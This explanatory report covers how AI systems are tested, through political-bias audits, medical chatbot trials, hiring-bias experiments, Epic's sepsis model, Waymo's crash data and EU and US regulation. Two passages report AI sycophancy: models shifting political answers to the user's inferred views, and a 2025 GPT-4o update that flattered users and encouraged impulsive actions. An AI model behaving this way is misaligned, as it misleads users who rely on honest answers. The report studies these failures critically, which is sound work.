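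OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure covers every kind of request, including recipes and computer code. If only one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, nearly a tenth of the political answers could show signs of bias and the estimate would still be correct.

Testers can't match political prompts as closely as CVs. Two versions of a CV describe the same work, so they should get the same answer, but arguments for and against a policy may have different amounts of evidence behind them. If they do, a model that makes both sides sound equally well supported is misleading, even though it is even-handed. Anthropic wants its models to be accurate as well as balanced, but its even-handedness score is higher when a model gives evidence of similar strength for each side, and it doesn't measure whether the facts are correct.

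Independent researchers have found more bias on some topics than the developers' averages suggest. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, adapted Anthropic's grading procedure for 11 models in 16 languages. Their grader rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven overall, but 25% to 40% of those on gender, immigration and climate change. Every model did worst on those three topics. When the grader rated a pair uneven, it usually judged that the model had helped the side arguing for the policy more than the side arguing against it.

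The overall share of even-handed pairs is less certain than the pattern. Three graders from different developers gave figures ranging from 85.9% to 97.2%, a wider range than the gap between GPT-5 and the best model in Anthropic's results. The researchers did not check these grades against human judgement. In a separate measurement, they found that the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in supposedly neutral texts as the choice of model did. A good score in English is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot's answers in Thai or Arabic.

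Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, came closer to a true perturbation test by keeping each question the same and changing only what the user said about their own politics. Six models answered 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of questions. That range rose to 85% to 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat and fell to 14% to 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

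The models lean left by default, as earlier studies had found, but they also adjust their answers to what the user seems to want to hear. A tester who asks each question once, without saying who is asking, will see only the default. How far the answers shift is somewhat uncertain, because the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and some models may have taken this as a request to answer in that role. A developer could check this by putting the user's politics in an earlier, unrelated message.

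### Who decides what counts as even-handed

For now, developers mostly set the standard themselves. Anthropic wrote the list of ideals behind its test, and says there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. OpenAI took its standard from the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, and wrote reference answers to guide the grader. OpenAI says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it has also held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Anthropic has published its prompts and the grader's instructions, so outsiders can rerun its test with different rules.

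Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its results while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". The US government has since required the AI it buys to be unbiased. A developer that hopes to sell to the government therefore has a reason to choose a measure on which its product does well, just as an employer has a reason to choose a comparison group that makes it look good.

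Asking ordinary people to judge would give the standard more legitimacy, but they would not always agree. In a similar exercise, Anthropic found that human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time, so their disagreement was much larger than the three-point spread between the top four models. A developer could recruit equal numbers of raters from each side of politics, hide which model wrote each answer, and publish the two sides' verdicts separately. There is much stronger reason to call an answer even-handed if conservatives and progressives both rate it as fair than if it satisfies only the developer's own grader.

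## Trials with people and records of use after release

Developers can run trials with people before release and keep records of use afterwards to find out whether patients mention the right symptoms or recruiters notice bad advice. Question sets, parity tests and paired CVs don't show this because they examine an AI system without the people who will use it. In several well-documented cases, trials or records of use have contradicted good results from earlier tests.

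### Medical chatbots with and without users

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared the two kinds of test directly. Their paper, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine. Everyone had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital.

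The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. The results below come from *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* (Science News) and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026).

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | Over 56% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | About 44% |
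| Control group | Over 40% | No worse than chatbot users |

About two-thirds of the chatbot users did not learn what might be wrong, and the control group did significantly better at naming the condition. A developer that tested only the models would have expected nearly every user to learn this. The researchers needed the control group to show that the chatbots had failed to help, because the users' poor results alone could not have shown it.

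Users often gave the chatbot only some of the relevant details, and some ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. According to Science News, two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model told them to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room, which could have been fatal.

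The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone who is really ill might describe the symptoms better or take more care over the answer. The models also date from 2024, though in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers cite studies of newer systems that found similar problems. A July 2026 test by Hua and colleagues offers some support. They gave three newer models four scripted cases that began with vague messages, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". In nine of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models initially asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines, although the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin.

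When given a short instruction to ask questions before advising, the models gave no premature advice in any of the 12 conversations. Even so, only one of the three models asked about illness or medicines in its first reply to the vomiting patient. The study shows how a consultation can go wrong, but four cases with one run of each are too few to estimate how often this happens. It also had no human participants, so it cannot establish whether people using the newest models do better than the Oxford volunteers.

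A trial's comparison group determines what the trial can show. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested whether specialised AI agents prepared patients for a medical appointment better than a basic chatbot. The trial ran through the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026, and all three arms used AI. Such a trial can show a developer which product to release, but a hospital deciding whether to offer any AI would also need a group that used no AI.

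### When a language model plays the user

Trials with people are slow, so many developers have a language model play the user. When Bean and colleagues tried this, their simulated patients identified a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants. The simulation correctly showed that conversation makes the task harder, but a developer relying on it would have greatly overestimated how much the chatbots would help.

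The same problem arises outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, so the agents being tested succeeded more often with them than with people.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated shoppers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the shopper changed success rates by up to nine percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so they are a poor basis for claiming that a system serves all groups equally well.

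Simulated users can still find faults cheaply before anyone is at risk. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test medical triage chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India. The simulated users were based on real conversations and checked by local teams. The developers reduced unsafe behaviour by adding explicit rules and fixing how the system routed messages. The paper calls for repeating the checks whenever the underlying model changes, and for live monitoring after release, because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones.

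Tests without real users can also exaggerate a danger. One study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated that study and found that the required answer format alone could change a model's failure rate on a single case from 0% to 100%. A trial with people would avoid some of this problem, because the testers could score what each person decided to do instead of fitting the model's prose into fixed categories.

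### A human reviewer can pass the bias on

Employers often respond to concerns about biased hiring software by saying that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested that safeguard on 528 people. Participants read a job description and five CVs, saw which candidates an AI system recommended, and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Four of the candidates, two white men and two men from one other racial group, had CVs that earlier raters had judged about equally good. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the system never recommended him.

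The researchers simulated the AI system, which let them control its bias. For moderate bias, they copied the preferences they had measured in real language models. For severe bias, the system recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. The analysis left out screenings in which participants chose the unqualified man, so in each remaining screening they had picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

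| AI advice | Screenings in which people chose more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Equal for both groups | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% |

Without biased advice, people treated the groups alike. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the system's. They resisted severely biased advice a little, but not enough to make the outcome fair. If 90% of shortlists contain two white candidates and one from the other group, and the remaining 10% contain one white candidate and two from the other group, the selection rates are 95% and 55%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.58 (55 divided by 95). The design does not exaggerate either group's losses, because everyone had to choose at least one candidate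 from each group, so the ratio could not fall below 0.5.

Scepticism about the software did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-paid jobs when the advice was severely biased against those candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations first seemed to reduce stereotyped choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so employers shouldn't rely on the test as a remedy.

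An important limitation of the experiment is that the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. They might have resisted more if the system had recommended someone clearly worse. There is some evidence that experts follow wrong advice too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians each answered 16 skin-disease questions before and after seeing a model's answer. The model's answers improved their accuracy overall but also led some of them to accept its errors.

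A claim that human review removes bias must therefore be tested separately. The employer can give reviewers the same applications with and without the software's advice, include cases where the advice is deliberately biased, and compare the selection rates. If the reviewers' impact ratio with the software is close to that of the software alone, their review is not correcting the bias. The finding also weakens the reasoning behind New York City's exemption for employers that give a recruiter's opinion as much weight as the software's score, because the score may already have influenced that opinion.

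### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores patients' sepsis risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Developers of such models usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

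Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model at three sites. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies covering more than 900,000 patients or hospital stays and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Results from individual outside evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

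The model lacked an independent test at hospitals unlike the original three that counted only warnings early enough to be useful. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the discrepancy. The first model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning at that point adds little. Epic had also scored the model against labels not based on a clinical definition of sepsis.

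Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these problems and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, using scores recorded while the model was in use.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
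| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were reasonably accurate. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. But a hospital could not safely have copied another's settings, because the threshold that caught 60% of cases at Emory was more than twice the one that did so at Michigan.

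A model with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Of every 1,000 Michigan encounters in the analysis, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or 163. So only 25 of the 188 flagged encounters (13%) involved sepsis. Nurses who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts, and the AUROC doesn't measure whether they will.

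The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before the results of a standard blood count were available, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without those results. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it gives a usable warning for only about 42% of all cases.

The study was not designed to show whether the alerts save lives. To find that out, a hospital would need to compare patients' outcomes with and without them. An improved version helps only the hospitals that install it, and according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

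### A risk score that predicted spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a different kind of medical score, which hospitals and insurers used to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra care, such as more nursing support. The score predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

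The researchers compared the scores with the health records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an accuracy test by race would have looked reassuring. But among patients who scored high enough to be considered automatically for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

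Here the developer had misread the accuracy test, because predicting spending well is not the same as identifying need. Records of use exposed this fault, but the developer could have found it years earlier, before release, by using the diagnoses in past hospital records as the ground truth and comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. When the researchers worked with the developer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the disparity in chronic conditions fell by 84%.

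### An update that passed its tests and flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

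OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before release. It used fixed question sets, safety tests, hands-on checks by staff and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users on the new version with those of users on the old one. The update generally did well on the question sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users.

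None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The company also misread the A/B test. People may well prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, so their approval was poor evidence that the update was good for them. Testing more users would have measured that approval more precisely without making it better evidence of benefit. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the update, so similar feedback helped cause the sycophancy and was then used to support the release.

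Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to testers' doubts. It also admitted it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A company that had tested its product on the earlier GPT-4o could therefore have been relying on results from before the model's behaviour changed.

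### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has some of the most extensive records of any AI system in use. According to the company, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's calculation that the cars were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 82% fewer.

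Those two figures imply about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. A count of 185 could vary by chance by roughly 27 either way, so if the human figure were exact, the reduction would be between about 79% and 85%. But the human figure is an estimate, and the main disagreement is about how to calculate it.

Waymo has to construct a comparison group because nobody randomly assigned trips to its cars and to human drivers. It uses police and mileage records to calculate the average human crash rate in the areas where it operates, then applies that rate to the distance its own cars have driven. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its published method also adjusts for injury crashes that people never report to the police. It adjusts for how much its cars drive in different parts of a city as well, because otherwise a company could look safe just by driving on quiet roads.

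An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute's percentage is lower than Waymo's, but it counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt.

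Choosing which crashes to count involves judgement. Driverless car companies must report incidents that an ordinary driver might never mention, so using every report would make their cars look worse than they are. The institute also discarded about 25% of the reported driverless crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not crashes (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical because data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

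His criticism is a good reason to publish the excluded cases, but it is unlikely to overturn the result. Waymo's true crash rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded more than two crashes for every one they counted. The result may not hold equally everywhere. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. Waymo's record there is less favourable, but it is also less certain because Waymo has driven far fewer miles there than in the other three cities.

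The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. That average is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced typical driving. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober professional driver in a new car would need a stricter comparison, in which Waymo's advantage would probably be smaller.

Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about fatal crashes. RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers, and Waymo's total mileage is just short of that.

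### Why California still banned Waymo from freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On another freeway, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department said cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

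Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries, and stopped its freeway rides in other states while it reviewed its performance. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California was the second there in 2026.

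The ban and the crash record are compatible. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, although it could easily have killed a road worker. An average over all miles can also hide a serious fault in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in 1,000 is in a construction zone, or about 271,000 of Waymo's miles. At the average human rate, human drivers would have about one injury crash over that distance. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as people in those zones, they would have about ten, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would change by less than one percentage point.

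Crash counts alone would therefore have been a poor test of whether the cars could handle construction zones. Waymo and the regulator needed to count how often the cars encountered one and how often they entered it wrongly. These near misses are more common than injuries, so they can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt.

### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release lets a developer collect evidence from real use while limiting the number of people a fault can affect. In the first stage, the system can run silently on real cases, with nobody seeing or acting on its output. When the four health systems switched to Epic's new model, they kept calculating the old model's scores in the background, which let the researchers compare the two on the same patients. A hospital can also run a new model in the background before staff start using it. This tests the model's predictions on local patients,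 but it cannot show whether nurses will respond to the alerts.

The developer can then give the system to a few informed users, expand to a small share of customers and finally release it to everyone. Paoletto says Waymo starts on closed tracks and then tests in phases on public roads. OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase after the GPT-4o withdrawal. Each stage needs a pass mark set in advance and someone with the authority to stop the release. OpenAI ran a small trial with users before its April update, but it measured approval and had no test that would have stopped the release for flattery.

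A release stage with more users can reveal rarer faults. By the 3/*n* rule, a stage needs about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of exposing a fault that seriously harms one user in 1,000. Releasing a system with that fault to a million people at once would harm about 1,000 of them if nobody intervened. A staged release could prevent most of that harm if the developer waits long enough for problems to appear and if users or staff recognise and report them.

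Monitoring also requires a record of how much people use the system. For driverless cars, twenty crashes could be an excellent record over 100 million miles or a terrible one over 100,000. US regulators require reports of driverless crashes, but most companies don't disclose their mileage, and Axios notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes it voluntarily. For a chatbot, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of conversations of each kind that each version of the model handled.

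Once people act on a system's output, they can change the outcomes used to judge it. Wong and colleagues defined suspected infection partly by whether a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert looks more accurate than it is. The share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model came into use, which is reassuring but does not rule out the problem. A hospital could get a clearer answer by introducing alerts on randomly chosen wards first and comparing deaths and treatment times with those on the other wards.

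### The risk to early users

The main objection to staged release is that it uses the first customers as test subjects. This objection has some force, because if a fault exists, a stage just large enough to have a 95% chance of exposing it will harm three users on average, however rare the fault is.

Developers can reduce that harm by stopping when they see signs of trouble, as the construction-zone cases show. They can also begin by running every test that puts nobody at risk. The comparison of illness at equal risk scores needed only old records, and a set of questions designed to invite flattery would have cost OpenAI very little. It is hard to justify using customers to find faults that such tests could have caught.

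To guard against the faults that remain, developers can borrow some protections from medical research. In the Google Health trial, an ethics board approved the study and participants gave informed consent. But volunteers may be healthier, more confident or better at using technology than later customers, so success with them doesn't prove that a system is ready for everyone. Consent also doesn't cover other people whom the system can hurt. The road workers on Highway 101 had no choice, unlike a passenger who decides to try a driverless taxi.

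Delaying release also harms people. If Waymo's estimate is roughly right, hundreds more injury crashes would have happened if the company had kept its cars off the road until their safety was beyond doubt. But nobody could have known that at the start, and the cars mostly injured different people from those they protected. A developer that wants the public to share the risk of early use should therefore publish its stopping rules and the results of each stage, and compensate the people it harms.

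## How regulators and courts use test results

A law can make test results a condition of selling an AI system, and some laws require developers to publish them. A court or agency can also weigh the results as evidence when someone alleges discrimination. These uses require different records. A regulator deciding whether a system may be sold needs to know whether its results met the required limit, while a court hearing a rejected applicant's case may also ask how the company responded to bad results.

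### What the EU requires before a sale

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law of the first kind. Its main testing duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the legal news site Mondaq, some of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are products that already need outside approval under EU law, such as many medical devices, or safety components of such products.

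*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the developer of a high-risk system to test it before selling it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The developer must therefore set the pass mark before the test, and must also judge the remaining risk acceptable.

The article sets no numerical thresholds, so the developer of a CV-screening tool could choose a minimum impact ratio, a maximum gap in true positive rates, or overall accuracy alone. An authority could object that accuracy alone doesn't suit a tool that may discriminate, but would have no official number to enforce.

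The word "probabilistic" could affect whether a tool passes. Suppose a developer requires its tool to approve at least 75% of qualified women, and in testing it approves 80 out of 100. The tool passes if only the test score counts. But with a sample of only 100 women, the true rate could be as low as about 73%, so the tool would fail if the developer had to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 75%. The article doesn't specify which standard applies.

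Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and test data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect and the places where it will operate. The article does not limit how much the system's decisions may differ between groups.

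Developers also have to state their assumptions about what the data measure, a less noticeable requirement that may be more useful than representativeness. The American health-care score that used spending to represent illness had plenty of data on both Black and white patients, so checking the numbers in each group would have found nothing wrong. Writing down "we assume that cost measures need" might have led someone to question that assumption.

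The developer then compiles a technical file to show that the system complies. Under an annex to the Act, the file must include the test data's main characteristics, the measures used for accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts, and dated, signed test reports. The developer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, as makers of toys and electrical goods sold in the EU do. The instructions given to buyers must state the system's accuracy, but buyers have no general right to see the file.

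Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the market regulator when their work requires it. A test that a developer ran to get its product on sale could therefore later help show that the product discriminates.

Many hiring tools use another company's language model. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the developer's duties, and the original developer must help by disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. The original developer doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor should check for such a clause before building on the system, because it may be unable to complete its own file without that help.

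### Who checks the developer's work

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. *Article 43* determines whether the developer can do it alone or needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other stand-alone uses | The developer |
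| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | Whoever the law for that product requires, often a notified body |

The developer of a hiring tool can therefore choose the measure, set the pass mark, run the test and sign the declaration without any outsider checking the result beforehand. New York City requires far less testing of such tools, but an independent auditor must do it.

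Self-assessment has practical advantages. It is common in EU product law, few outside assessors have the right skills, and a developer that signs a false declaration risks a fine. But a fine deters only if someone is likely to find the fault. Bias in a hiring tool is less visible than a fire caused by a faulty appliance, because a rejected applicant cannot see how the tool treated everyone else.

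The European Commission can later require outside assessment of hiring, credit and similar systems. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. To judge self-assessment properly, it would need experts to repeat the assessment for a sample of products, similar to how New York's State Comptroller rechecked the city's review of 32 companies.

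According to the German engineering association VDE, an AI system that has passed an assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification, unless the developer planned and documented the change at the outset. The exception suits a system that keeps learning within known limits. A vendor that replaces the language model in its hiring tool would find it harder to argue that it had planned for the new model's behaviour.

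### New deadlines and missing standards

These duties do not yet bind developers of high-risk systems. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal, postponed them days before that date. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the main reasons.

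A developer can also keep selling a system without an assessment if it lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of the same type and model before the relevant date, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid large changes, possibly including changes that would reduce bias. Most AI products change too often for the exemption to last indefinitely. Still, an employer that buys a hiring tool in 2028 should ask whether the tool has gone through the assessment or is exempt.

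The missing standards matter because a developer that follows a "harmonised" standard (one the EU has officially recognised) is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the AI Act's first such standard, which covers quality management. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

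A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, such as who is responsible for testing and how staff keep records. A company could follow it and still choose a poor measure of bias. The standards on risk management and bias deal more directly with test results, but Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists them as drafts. Until the EU recognises such standards, developers of face-recognition systems seem unable to use the self-assessment option, because they have no complete set of standards to apply.

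### Permission to use sensitive data

Parity tests need data on race or disability, but EU privacy law restricts its use. The AI Act originally let only developers of high-risk systems use this data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers, and to developers of other AI systems and models. The recitals give the example of tools that score risk for public permits and can prevent some groups from getting services.

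Under the new rule, Article 4a, the data must be strictly necessary, and the company must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. The company must also restrict and document access to the data, keep other parties from seeing it, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

Two of these conditions make independent checking harder. The ban on giving other parties access to the data may make it hard for a company to use a third-party tester, although a contractor under the company's control might not count as another party. The requirement to delete the data means that an outsider who later doubts the result may be unable to recalculate it. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the counts for each group, such as how many qualified people the system approved and rejected, after deleting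 the individual records. Very small groups would need extra care, since a count of one or two could identify someone.

For systems outside the high-risk category, the rule permits bias testing but doesn't require it. A company that doesn't want to know whether its system is biased can still avoid collecting the data, but it can no longer as easily cite privacy law as the reason.

### Medical devices in the United States

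The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reviewing medical AI before sale long before the EU had an AI law. For the riskiest devices, developers must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Most AI devices take an easier route, called 510(k), in which the developer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If the developer of the older device tested it mostly on white patients, a newer device could match it without anybody learning how well either works for Black patients.

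The FDA publishes a summary of its review for most devices. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined these documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, so at most 3.6% could have reported accuracy by race.

Reporting by sex is better but still uncommon. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) found clinical performance studies in the summaries of 505 out of 903 devices. Of these 505, 145 gave sex-specific data, or 29% of the devices with studies and 16% of all devices.

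A developer may have run a test even if the FDA's public summary omits the result. Developers send the FDA much more than it publishes, and its reviewers may have seen results by race or sex. The two studies therefore measure what a hospital can learn from the public record. For a hospital whose patients differ from those in the trial, that matters more than whether the test was run, because the hospital cannot adjust for a difference it doesn't know about.

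The FDA lets developers agree with it in advance on how they will change an AI device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests for each and the results needed to pass. A developer that stays within the plan can update the product without a new application. This works only if the plan is specific, because a promise to maintain "similar performance" would allow accuracy to fall a little with every update.

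### California makes testing evidence

California's employment rules, which took effect on 1 October 2025, clarify how existing discrimination law applies to automated decisions, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rules affect what happens if an applicant or employee alleges discrimination after a hiring tool is used, but they don't require anyone to test the tool beforehand.

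CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* says that evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both claims and defences. Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace* quotes the aspects of testing that count. Either side could question an expert witness about each of these aspects. Manatt adds that employers must keep the related records for at least four years.

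| Aspect of the testing | A question for the employer |
|---|---|
| Quality | Did the test include enough people from each group to detect a serious gap? |
| Efficacy | Could this method find the kind of bias the applicant alleges? |
| Recency | Did testers run the version and settings that rejected the applicant? |
| Scope | Did they cover the applicant's group, such as older or disabled people? |
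| Results | How large were the gaps, and how uncertain? |
| Response | What did the employer change, and did it test again? |

A weak test may give an employer little legal protection. Suppose an employer tests a tool on 100 men and 100 women, and it selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The gap isn't statistically significant, so the employer starts using the tool. Over the next year, the tool assesses 2,500 men and 2,500 women and selects them at the same rates as before. The ten-point gap is now seven times its standard error, too large to plausibly be due to chance. The applicants' lawyers would argue that the original test was too small and that the employer should have repeated it as more records came in.

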